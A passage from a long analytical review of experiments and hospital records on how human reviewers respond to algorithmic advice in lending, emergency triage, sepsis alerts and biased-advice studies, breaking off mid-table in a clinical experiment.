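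Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, varied the same two factors, how much information evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. Each evaluator first made a decision alone, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The final decisions were better than those made by the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

According to Lu's research summary, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons increased the value of working with the algorithm when they had plenty of other information and reduced it when they had little. A plausible explanation is that an evaluator with little information cannot check the reasons, so she can only be persuaded or put off by them.

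Lu told ASU News, in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, that showing the algorithm's main signals in the experiment did not substantially raise the rate of disagreement but made overrides more selective and more effective. The algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a small number of cases. They were mainly fewer wrongful refusals, without a significant increase in risky approvals.

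Evaluators were helped most by signs of inconsistency in the algorithm's output, such as a recommendation to refuse an applicant when most of the highlighted factors counted in her favour. In such cases, they were more likely to disagree with the algorithm and more likely to be right. When their way of deciding merely differed from the algorithm's, they disagreed more often but did not make better decisions.

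Lu also reported that excessive disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse, as expected when the algorithm is so accurate. But the experimenters randomly assigned information and reasons, not the amount of disagreement. Evaluators who disagreed constantly may have been worse at the job in other ways, so a lender can't use this finding to decide how many overrides to allow.

The two microloan papers share two authors, a research grant and the same two experimental factors, so they don't provide fully independent confirmation of each other. They also differ on one point. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, extra information without explanations gave no gain over the software, whereas Wang and colleagues report gains from collaboration more generally. Having evaluators commit to a decision first might explain some of the difference.

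An AI's explanations help only if reviewers want to read them. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants played loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans using an AI's predictions. When their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers. They were also slow to see that an explanation could be useful alongside their own information. The participants were not working lenders, but a bank that pays its staff based on defaults could have the same problem.

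Some evidence also supports showing reviewers less detail. According to the abstract of *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction - Experiment 1*, loan underwriters can make better decisions when they see a coarser version of an AI's prediction, provided the threshold is well chosen. For example, an underwriter might see "high risk" instead of a 23% chance of default. People often misjudge how much weight to give a probability, so a coarser signal can be easier to use well.

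In May 2025, Hoong and Dreyfuss registered a two-stage follow-up with loan officers, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction: Experiment II*. The first stage shows each officer several kinds of signal, and the second uses the officer's past decisions to set a personal threshold. They do not appear to have published the results as of October 2026, so it is unclear whether adapting the signal to each officer works better than giving everyone the same one.

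### Why the results are compatible

The experiments compared different things.

| Experiment | What differed between the groups | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Whether a person or the software underwrote the loan | Who does better alone |
| Costello and colleagues | How easily a supplier could change the software's limit | Whether more discretion is better than less |
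| Lu and Zhang | Information, explanations and whether people and software worked together | When a person improves on the software |
| Wang and colleagues | Information and visible reasons, after a first independent decision | What helps a person reject the right advice |

Someone who makes more errors than the software can still improve its decisions. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applications, the software gets 100 wrong and an underwriter working alone gets 150 wrong. The car loan experiment measures the difference between the two working alone. Now suppose the underwriter reviews the software's decisions and overrides 40 of them, 30 correctly and 10 wrongly. The total falls to 80 errors, fewer than either would make alone. If seeing the software's reasons helps her get 35 of the 40 overrides right, the total falls to 70, even though she overrides the same number of decisions.

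Reviewing the software's decisions can improve them only if the underwriter makes different mistakes from the software and has some idea which cases those are. The car loan experiment does not show whether its underwriters could have improved decisions this way. Su and colleagues (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, registered a trial at one bank that could compare loan officers alone, an AI assistant alone, and officers who can consult the assistant.

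The findings on difficult cases are harder to reconcile. Underwriters did worst on complex car loans, while suppliers added the most value with customers about whom little was public. But a case can be difficult for two reasons. A car buyer with a low credit score and large debts may be unpredictable because her future income is uncertain, and reading her file more carefully won't resolve that. A small firm without public accounts may be unpredictable only to outsiders, because its supplier knows how often the firm orders and may have heard that it lost its largest customer.

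Reviewers are therefore more likely to do better than the software when they know, or can find out, something relevant that it doesn't have. How difficult a case is for the software is a poor guide to whether they will do better.

### Choosing the cases for review

For the car lender, this suggests leaving simple loans to the system, since people did no better on them and cost more. The lender shouldn't send complex loans to underwriters just because they are hard for the system to predict. If it does send them, it should at least check that the underwriter can get new information and has no bonus or sales target that depends on approving the loan. Someone who had no part in making the offer should review loans that fall just inside a limit.

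A trade creditor has a better case for human discretion. It could let staff adjust credit limits for customers they deal with directly and for whom there is little public information, and follow the model for large, well-documented companies. When several suppliers are competing for a customer, the creditor should first decide whether it wants prompt payment or more sales. A model trained only to predict late payment doesn't account for sales, and staff may choose between the two without telling anyone.

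The microloan results challenge the usual practice of referring applicants with middling scores to a person. Lu and Zhang recommend leaving borderline cases to the machine and having people re-examine cases in which the applicant's features don't form a consistent pattern.

There is still a good argument for the referral band, which is that a modest new fact can change the decision only for an applicant near the cut-off. A lender that earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $900 on a default breaks even at a 10% risk of default. Suppose the model puts one applicant at 12% and another at 30%, and a phone call then turns up information that halves each applicant's risk. The first falls to 6% and becomes worth approving, with an expected profit of $40, but the second falls only to 15%, where the lender would still expect to lose $50.

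But this assumes the 30% was about right. If the model has treated parental leave as a permanent loss of income, the second applicant's true risk may be 5%, and a lender that reviews only borderline scores will never discover the error. The two approaches therefore catch different errors. A referral band suits reviewers who can gather more facts, while reviewing inconsistent cases is better at finding applicants whose data the model has misinterpreted. If reviewers see only the score and the data behind it, neither approach is likely to help much.

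*The Power of Disagreement* suggests a more specific trigger for review, a conflict between the model's recommendation and its stated reasons. A lender's software could refer these cases automatically. Nobody has yet shown that this works outside the experiment, and it would miss errors where the recommendation matches the stated reasons.

Rules that rely on what applicants write about themselves may need revising as more applicants use AI to write it. In a randomised experiment that Lu describes, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and the share written with a language model varied from none to 75%. When 15 to 30% of applicants used one, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers and defaults did not rise. At 60 to 75%, the applications read too much alike, and evaluators put in less effort and refused more good borrowers without catching more bad ones.

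## What hospital records show about staff responses to triage tools and alerts

Lenders can choose which applications a person reviews, but nurses have to triage nearly every patient who walks into an emergency department. The main choice for hospitals that buy triage software is therefore whether nurses see its suggestion before or after choosing a triage level themselves.

Unaided triage is often inaccurate. ACEP Now reported in 2023 on a study of 5.3 million visits to 21 American hospitals that used the Emergency Severity Index. Nurses assigned the wrong level to about one patient in three, and put only 66% of the patients who needed life-stabilising treatment in level 1 or 2.

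### Before or after the nurse decides

TriageGO suggests a triage level within seconds, while the nurse is still entering the patient's details. As Levin, Steinhart and colleagues explain in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), the tool uses age, sex, vital signs, the main complaint, existing medical problems and how the patient arrived. It estimates three risks from these: death in hospital or admission to intensive care, emergency surgery, and ordinary admission. If either of the first two is high enough, the tool suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the chance of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the suggested level with a short explanation in plain language, and can accept that level or choose another.

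Nurses using the Emergency Severity Index sort patients below level 2 by how many resources they will need, while TriageGO estimates whether they will be admitted. These measures can differ from each other and from urgency. A patient in anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, needs treatment at once but may go home the same day. Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning*, raised this objection to tools that derive a triage level from predicted outcomes. The maker of a rival tool funded their study, but the objection seems right, so nurses will sometimes disagree with TriageGO because they are using the index correctly.

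The American company Mednition trained its rival tool, KATE, on past triage levels instead of outcomes. KATE gives no alert until the nurse has chosen a level. According to Worcester Business Journal's *Since becoming first in nation to implement new emergency room AI program*, nurses at UMass Memorial Medical Center in Massachusetts see an alert only if their level differs from KATE's. The alert may point to something in the records that the patient didn't mention, such as a weakened immune system. It can also reveal a typing error, such as a heart rate of 18 entered because the nurse swapped the heart and breathing rates. The nurse then changes the level or keeps it.

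Suppose a nurse is inclined to give a feverish man level 4, and the software puts him at level 3. With TriageGO, she may see the 3 first and agree with it. The log then records 3 as both the suggestion and the decision, as it would for a nurse who had already thought 3. With KATE, she enters 4, gets an alert and reconsiders. If the hospital stores each step, its log records her own initial judgment and whether she changed it after the alert.

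KATE's order therefore does more to preserve the nurse's independent judgement, though it has weaknesses too. A nurse who expects KATE to catch her mistakes may put less thought into her first choice. She gets no alert when she and KATE make the same mistake, and she could take the silence as confirmation. An advantage of TriageGO's order is that its explanation can draw her attention to a risk while she is still questioning the patient. These are inferences from how the tools work, not measured effects.

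### TriageGO in three emergency departments

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor et al., 2025) compares visits to three emergency departments in the 180 days before and after each adopted TriageGO, an AI triage tool, covering 174,648 visits in total. The departments, all in one health system in the northeastern United States, adopted the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. Nurses' use of the triage levels changed considerably after adoption.

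| Triage level | Visits before | Visits after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 or 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All | 83,404 | 91,244 |

The number of patients in the two most urgent levels hardly changed, even though over 9% more people came. Nurses used level 3 less often and levels 4 and 5 much more often. This matters because level 3 patients tend to wait longest.

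The median stay in the department fell from 311 minutes to 292. After adjusting for other changes, the researchers attributed 15.6 minutes of the 19-minute drop to the tool. Nurses also became better at recognising patients who later died in hospital or went to intensive care, according to the press article *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), and the most urgent patients reached critical care more than two hours sooner. The study didn't establish whether patients ended up healthier.

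The study also had no randomised control group. The staggered start makes it less likely that a single event explains the results, but seasonal illness and the later stages of the pandemic could still have affected a comparison of one half-year with the next.

A hospital can have a financial reason to keep a triage tool that makes a department faster, whether or not nurses think about each suggestion. Levin and colleagues calculated that revenue at the three departments rose by $15.4 million between the two periods, as they handled more patients without extra staff or space. Of this, $12.6 million was additional margin if most of a department's costs are fixed, but only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same amount. Levin works for Danaher, a medical technology company, so he isn't disinterested. But even the lower estimate would give a hospital a financial reason to keep the tool.

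### What agreement with the tool can mean

The nurses in Taylor's study recorded whether they agreed with each AI suggestion and then assigned their own level. Nurses who usually agreed generally performed better than the AI alone, while those who often disagreed performed worse than the AI on every comparison.

A nurse who accepted every suggestion would perform exactly as well as the AI. The high-agreement nurses outperformed it, so they must have overridden it sometimes, and mostly when it was wrong. Their results therefore don't show that nurses should agree with the AI more often.

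Suppose the AI puts 200 of every 1,000 patients in the wrong triage category. One nurse changes 50 of its suggestions, correcting 35 errors and introducing 15, which leaves 180 errors. Another changes 300, correcting 80 errors and introducing 220, which leaves 340. The second nurse's reviews do change results, and she corrects more than twice as many of the AI's errors as the first, but her patients are worse off than if she had accepted every suggestion.

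The group average doesn't show how any particular nurse worked. A high-agreement group could include some nurses who accept every suggestion and others who choose their disagreements well. Taylor and colleagues also allow that these nurses may have "possessed greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (the decision-support tool), so a high agreement rate could reflect skill or deference. To find out which, a hospital would need to know the level each nurse would have chosen without the suggestion, which isn't recorded under TriageGO's order of events.

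The study is decent evidence that nurses with TriageGO sorted patients differently and probably better, but weaker evidence about how they reviewed its suggestions. Taylor's team concluded that keeping human decisions is critical, which fits the results of the high-agreement group but not those of the low-agreement group.

### KATE on old records and in use

Ivanov and colleagues tested KATE on records of visits to two American hospitals in 2015 and 2016. Three clinicians agreed on the correct level for 729 patients. The nurses on duty had assigned that level to 59.8% of them, and KATE assigned it to 75.9%, about the same as the three clinicians working individually. Leaving aside level 1, which had only five patients, the gap was largest at level 2, where nurses had correctly identified 41% of the patients and KATE identified 80%.

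The comparison somewhat favours KATE. The study's clinicians, who set the right answers, had earlier corrected many of the records KATE trained on. Like KATE, they worked only from the written record, whereas the nurses had seen the patients and may have noticed that some looked much better or worse than their charts suggested.

For those corrected training records, the researchers picked 19,652 cases in which an early version of KATE disagreed with the nurse, which is when the current tool raises an alert. The clinicians sided with the nurse in 41% of them and changed her level in the other 59%, though not necessarily to the one KATE had predicted. If these records were typical, a nurse who accepted every alert from that version would have replaced a correct level with a wrong one about four times in ten. KATE then trained on the corrections and improved, so its later alerts should be more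 reliable. But even a tool that is much more accurate than nurses overall can be wrong in a large share of the cases where they disagree.

The 2020 paper left the effect of live alerts on nurses to future research. Most of the evidence since then comes from hospitals that bought KATE. UMass Memorial introduced it in February 2023, and about 18 months later the Worcester Business Journal reported that triage accuracy had risen from 55% to 65%. The hospital had also updated its use of the Emergency Severity Index during that time. It has since extended KATE to five more emergency departments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul*.

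Inspira Health, a four-hospital system in New Jersey, adopted KATE in mid-2024. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI and triage redesign*, an article sponsored by Mednition, reports that under-triage of high-risk patients (giving them a less urgent level than they need) fell from 51.1% to 39.9%. Inspira also created two nursing roles in the same overhaul, one to manage the flow of patients and one for the sickest, so KATE may not account for the whole drop.

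Neither hospital explained in its account who decided which triage level was correct. If KATE did, some of the improvement may only mean that nurses agreed with KATE more often. To check this, an independent panel like the one in the 2020 study would have to grade a sample of visits from before and after KATE was introduced. Even if the Inspira figures are accurate, nurses using KATE still under-triaged two in five high-risk patients. For each of these patients, either KATE raised no alert or the nurse kept the original level despite one, and the two failures would need different remedies.

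Nurses can have good reasons to keep the level they assigned. Ken Shanahan, who runs emergency nursing services at UMass Memorial, gives the example of a patient who says his heart races because hospitals make him anxious. KATE takes only the heart rate into account. Shanahan also says that before KATE, nurses gave some patients too low a level so that they could go to a quicker treatment area. The nurses meant well, but the area filled up with patients who needed hours of care. KATE doesn't take into account how crowded the department is, so its alert prompts nurses to reconsider levels they chose for reasons unrelated to the patient's condition. Shanahan says these errors have stopped, though he gives no figures.

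How free nurses feel to override an alert depends partly on how managers use the data. UMass managers had to assure nurses that they would not use KATE to punish mistakes. Inspira gives each nurse a performance dashboard and uses it to decide who needs more training. This could help a new nurse a lot, but if the dashboard counts every disagreement with KATE as an error, she will also learn to accept alerts she has good reason to reject.

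### Asking nurses first

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nurses' judgement improves software's predictions of which patients will be admitted. Triage nurses at six hospitals of the Mount Sinai system in New York separately recorded whether they expected each patient to be admitted. More than 500 nurses took part, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*.

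The researchers trained a model on 1.8 million earlier visits and compared it with the nurses on 46,912 visits in September and October 2024. In the published version, nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%. The nurses identified 64.8% of the patients who were later admitted, against 70.8% for the model. These figures imply that about a fifth of patients were admitted, which gives roughly the following results for every 1,000 visits:

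| | Nurses | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions correctly predicted | 127 of 196 | 139 of 196 |
| Admissions missed | 69 | 57 |
| Patients wrongly expected to be admitted | 115 | 89 |
| Total errors | 184 | 146 |

Adding the nurses' predictions to the model did not make it more accurate. This matters more than the nurses' lower score, because someone less accurate than a model can still improve it by noticing things it misses. Here the nurses' predictions apparently contained almost no useful information that the model lacked.

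Nurses may still have something to add at triage. They predicted admission with only a yes or no, which couldn't show how confident they were. Admission also depends on later test results and a doctor's decision, and triage nurses train to judge how long a patient can safely wait rather than to predict admission.

The study also combined the two predictions by a statistical rule, whereas a nurse reviewing a suggestion can choose when to object. Taylor's high-agreement nurses may have outperformed the AI by choosing in this way. Still, the Mount Sinai result makes it hard to defend a review in which the nurse sees the same information as the model and only gives a second opinion. She is more likely to help if she is asked what the record leaves out.

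### Chatbots and newer tools

Studies of large language models in triage have mostly compared the models with staff. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026) treated a physician's assessment of each child as the correct answer. Nurses matched it for 53.1% of patients, ChatGPT 4o for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. The two models differed from each other more than either differed from the nurses, and both are now well behind the latest models. The comparison doesn't show how nurses would respond to either model's advice. They might have caught many of Grok's errors, or adopted them.

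Hong, Crowder and colleagues, in *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, reviewed 40 studies published up to April 2026. They found that the systems' effects on patients' outcomes and their fit with nurses' work remain poorly defined. Generative AI tended to assign levels that were too urgent. Correcting this error is awkward for a reviewer because it means making a patient wait longer than the software advised, and few nurses will want that on the record if the patient gets worse. The review also found that clinicians considered technical charts of a model's reasoning burdensome and preferred short written summaries tied to clinical guidelines, which are closer to what TriageGO displays.

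Adoption is outpacing this evidence in some places. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* reports that nine emergency departments in Shanghai were using the same AI system to recommend triage levels by mid-2025. The study surveyed the nurses about their willingness to use the system, so it can't show how often they changed its recommendations.

### Sepsis alerts that doctors had to answer

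Deterioration alerts can arrive whether or not a nurse has finished triage. They interrupt staff who are doing something else, often about patients they have already seen, so hospitals first have to find out whether anyone responds.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) covers the system's use at five hospitals over two years. A doctor or other senior clinician evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those.

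Out of 1,000 alerts, clinicians evaluated 890, confirming about 340 and rejecting about 550. The other 110 were never evaluated. These figures are better evidence of substantive review than most override logs because they distinguish alerts that someone rejected from those that nobody opened. The high number of rejections also suggests that clinicians weren't accepting alerts automatically. It doesn't prove that each evaluation was careful, since a clinician can reject an alert in a second.

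Clinicians who had dealt with a TREWS alert before were more likely to respond to a new one, and more likely to confirm it when the patient had sepsis. Experience seems to have made them more willing to use the system and better at using it, although clinicians who liked TREWS from the start would also have gained more experience with it.

Patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. In a companion study of 6,877 such patients, Adams and colleagues (2022) found that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert that quickly. Both figures are adjusted for how ill the patients were.

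Every patient in the comparison had an alert, and the groups differed in how quickly somebody confirmed it, so these results don't show that the alert saved 3.3 lives per hundred patients. Doctors confirm alerts quickly when sepsis is obvious, and they would probably have treated those patients quickly anyway. The adjustment can only account for differences that appear in the records. The comparison also leaves out patients without sepsis whose alerts were confirmed by mistake and who may have had antibiotics they didn't need. Suchi Saria, who led the research, founded a company to sell the technology.

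### Nurses who screen the alerts

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, uses a tool called Advance Alert Monitor to estimate the risk that a patient will deteriorate within the next 12 hours. When the risk is high enough, the tool first alerts a specially trained nurse at a remote centre rather than the ward staff. The nurse reads the patient's record and, if concerned, calls a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and brings in the doctor.

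A remote nurse who reviews alerts first has time to do so because she isn't also caring for patients at the bedside, and she can see the whole record. Ward staff get fewer interruptions, and each one comes from a colleague who can explain her concern. But the remote nurse can't see the patient, and if she wrongly dismisses an alert, nobody on the ward will know there was one.

Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, evaluated the programme as 19 hospitals adopted it in stages between 2016 and 2019. They compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals with the programme to patients who would have triggered an alert at hospitals that didn't have it yet. After adjustment, the first group was 16% less likely to die within 30 days.

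This is a stronger design than the TREWS comparison, because the control patients had equally worrying scores but no one responded to those scores through the programme. However, the study wasn't randomised, and care at these hospitals may have improved for other reasons over three years. It also tested the model, the remote nurses and the rapid-response teams together, so the results don't show how much the nurses' screening contributed, or whether patients would have done as well if every alert had gone straight to the ward.

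### When most alerts are wrong

Epic, a medical records software company, built a model to predict sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals used. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. At the threshold the paper examined, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and the model missed 67% of all patients with sepsis.

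A clinician would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, assuming only one alert per patient, and she might already know that this patient has sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or one in every 38 flagged patients.

A doctor who closed all of these alerts unread would be right 88% of the time, so her experience would give her little reason to change. An auditor couldn't tell from a very high dismissal rate whether she was neglecting her patients or had correctly learned that the alerts were poor. Telling her to take alerts more seriously would mainly take up her time. The hospital would do better to fix the model or raise the threshold, although the model would miss even more cases at a higher threshold.

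The figures come from one hospital and describe Epic's original model, which the company overhauled in 2022, so they shouldn't be taken as the performance of its current software. They do show why a response rate is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the alerts are. Clinicians confirmed 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, and a similar confirmation rate for Epic's original model would have been far too high.

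### A bias that doctors could not see case by case

Errors by triage tools and ward alerts usually affect one patient at a time. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied an error that affected a whole group. A large American hospital used a commercial algorithm to help choose patients for a programme that gave extra support to people with complex health needs. The data came from 2013 to 2015.

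The programme included a form of human review. It automatically identified patients with risk scores in the top 3% for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who received further information about them and considered whether they should enrol.

The algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so they tended to cost less than white patients who were equally ill. *AI Triage in Primary Care* cites this mechanism as a warning for newer triage systems. At the score that led to automatic identification, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Without the bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of the automatically identified group instead of 17.7%.

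The doctors corrected only a small part of this disparity, far less than an algorithm trained to predict health instead of cost would have. They had the authority to enrol patients and information that the algorithm lacked. But a doctor considering a Black patient at the 60th percentile could not know that the patient was as sick as white patients with much higher scores, because seeing the pattern required comparing thousands of patients with the same score. Patients whom the algorithm had wrongly placed below the 55th percentile weren't referred to their doctors at all.

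The enrolment data don't show how carefully each doctor considered a referral, and some patients may have declined a place, so doctors may have tried to correct more of the bias than the final figures suggest. Changing the algorithm was still more effective. When the researchers worked with its manufacturer to make it predict a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

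## Experiments in which reviewers were given wrong or biased advice

The doctors in Obermeyer's study could not tell which patients the algorithm had underrated. Override logs also seldom show which recommendations were wrong. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deliberately putting errors in the advice and counting how many reviewers follow it, though they usually use imaginary loans and patients.

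### Bankers with a biased adviser

In the summer of 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment of this kind with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany. The 705 who worked in banking chose whom to lend to, and the 706 who worked in human resources chose whom to hire. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

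The applicants were 528 members of the public who had played what economists call a trust game earlier that year. Each borrowed 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, and put it into a project that returned 300. They could then send the lender any amount from 0 to 300, and on average they sent 108. For the hiring half of the experiment, the same people added up as many sums as they could in five minutes.

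The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" AI predicted performance from age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality, which reduced measured accuracy in the banking task from 91.7% to 84.5%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers didn't test the models on separate data.

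Each professional first stated which characteristics they preferred in an applicant, then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair AI's grades and a third saw the generic AI's. The grades came with an explanation that marked each characteristic as a plus or a minus. The researchers warned the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. They paid the bankers according to how much one of their chosen borrowers had sent back.

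Participants mostly resisted the advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, but those who had an AI earned no more than those who decided alone.

The advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Without an AI, they favoured women over comparable men and Germans over comparable Italians. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. Their oversight did not stop the AI's discrimination, even though they were free to ignore its advice and knew about the risk.

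### Ignoring most advice and still absorbing its bias

In a 2024 summary, EU Policy Lab, the Joint Research Centre's policy unit, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Its 2025 summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*, warned that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. These findings can both be true, because advice with only a small influence can do a lot of damage if it is always biased in the same direction.

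Suppose a reviewer chooses between a man and a woman with equal qualifications in 1,000 pairs. Without advice, she picks the woman 52% of the time. Now an AI recommends the man in every pair. She ignores it in 900 pairs, picking 468 women as she would have anyway, and follows it in the other 100. In total she picks 468 women and 532 men, so her slight preference for women has become a preference for men even though she ignored the advice 90% of the time. If the AI had recommended men and women equally often, she would have picked 518 women.

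This is why a high override rate is poor protection against a biased system. It also means that a person can show algorithm aversion and still be influenced by the system's bias. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That seems right as a description of how little they followed the grades, but inattention could explain some of it. A participant who clicked at random to finish sooner would also choose the better-graded applicant about half the time.

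Participants' stated preferences predicted their choices, so the choices weren't all random. These preferences had about the same influence with either AI as without one. The researchers found no sign that an AI helped prejudiced people discriminate more precisely by giving them a neutral baseline to adjust, which they had worried might happen.

Reviewers who depart from the grades so often presumably reduce the effect of the generic AI's bias compared with letting it decide alone, but they also discard much of what it gets right. To improve on the AI's decisions, they would have had to reject the part of each grade that came from gender and nationality and keep the rest. They could have done this, because the screen showed the grade for each characteristic separately.

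The result is limited evidence about lending because the experiment used a trust game. Every borrower had the money to repay, so the lender was predicting generosity rather than the risk that someone would lose a job. A banker's experience is of little use in predicting generosity. The participants also saw only the characteristics that the AI could use, and had to pick one of two applicants instead of approving or refusing each separately.

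In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees said they thought they were better than an AI at judging a person's particular situation, which the experiment gave them little chance to do. They also said they lacked feedback on whether decisions turned out well and wanted guidance on when to override. They saw their job as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. A reviewer with that attitude is unlikely to correct a problem caused partly by those guidelines.

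### Better predictions and fewer loans

Ben Green, who doubts that people can do what oversight policies require of them, tested this with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In their 2019 paper, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, they asked online workers to predict risk for loan applicants and criminal defendants with the help of a risk score. They built the scores from past cases and planted no errors in them, so the mistakes were ordinary ones.

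Almost every way of presenting the score made people's predictions more accurate. But in every condition, participants couldn't judge their own accuracy or the score's, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better. They also responded to it in biased ways. The score most likely helped because it was usually better than an untrained person, not because people knew when to trust it.

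A second experiment found that even accurate advice can change decisions in unintended ways. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) had 2,140 laypeople in the United States make simulated decisions about either bail or government loans for home improvements. A government lender must weigh the risk of default against the aim of helping people on low incomes, so the lowest-risk decision isn't necessarily the best one.

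The score could have changed how risky participants thought an applicant was, or how much risk they were willing to accept. Comparing decisions made with and without a score would not separate these effects, so Green and Chen compared decisions at the same level of perceived risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that participants without a score approve 60 of every 100 applicants they believe have a 20% chance of defaulting. If participants with a score approve only 55 of every 100 applicants they believe have the same chance, the score has made them more cautious.

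In the loan setting, the score improved participants' predictions but made them more averse to risk at every level of perceived risk, and this shift reduced government aid by 8.3%. In the bail setting, the score made participants more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%.

A bank could easily miss such a change. Its managers set the cut-off to reflect how much risk they want, but a prominent risk score could lead underwriters to apply a stricter standard of their own in the referral band. The default rate would then fall, which would look like a success. Every recommendation could have been correct, so even a careful audit of the software wouldn't find the cause.

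### When an explanation encourages the wrong check

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, has tested whether explanations help people notice a wrong credit decision. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, recruited 8,860 British adults online. The participants were consumers, not lenders' staff, and were asked to imagine being the applicant and either accept or challenge the decision. The FCA doesn't appear to have published a similar experiment with professional reviewers of credit decisions.

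Participants knew that the algorithm could make errors, and they earned money for correct answers. They judged five cases, of which the algorithm had decided two correctly and wrongly refused three. In one refusal, it used false data, a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile. In another, it refused someone with an income of £180,000 solely because of past debt collection. In the third, it failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

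The control group saw all the data available to the algorithm, along with where it came from and how it compared with past applicants' data, but nothing about how the algorithm used it. The other groups all saw which features mattered and in which direction. Some saw only that, some also saw details about the data, and some saw those details and the exact decision rule.

| Case | Data only | Features | Features and data | Features, data and rule |
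|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five cases | 82% correct | −3 points | −4 | −7 |
| False data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much weight on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant facts not considered | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

The explanations made people slightly better at finding false data but much worse at noticing that the algorithm's reasoning was poor. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see the rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule itself makes sense. People who saw how the algorithm worked were also 4 to 6 points more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision.

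The overall scores are less informative than the separate rows. Three of the four refusals were wrong, so a participant who challenged every refusal and accepted the one approval would have scored 80%, close to the control group's 82%. The last two rows also depend on what counts as an error. The researchers used a simplified model of missed payments, and a real lender could have its own reasons for refusing a rich applicant with a record of debt collection.

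The finding is still a useful warning for banks, whose underwriters may be even more used to checking whether somebody has applied a rule properly. It is also consistent with the microloan experiments, in which reasons helped evaluators who had plenty of other information. Lu advised in ASU News making a model's reasoning visible "when appropriate", and the FCA results suggest that a lender should test to find out when that is.

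### Clinicians given bad advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., *JAMA*, 2023) is a well-known medical experiment on biased advice. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

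Clinicians judged two cases without help, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%, and then six with an AI's predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased the model in three of the six. One version, for example, leaned towards pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap over the chest X-ray that marked the areas the model had relied on.

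| Advice | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
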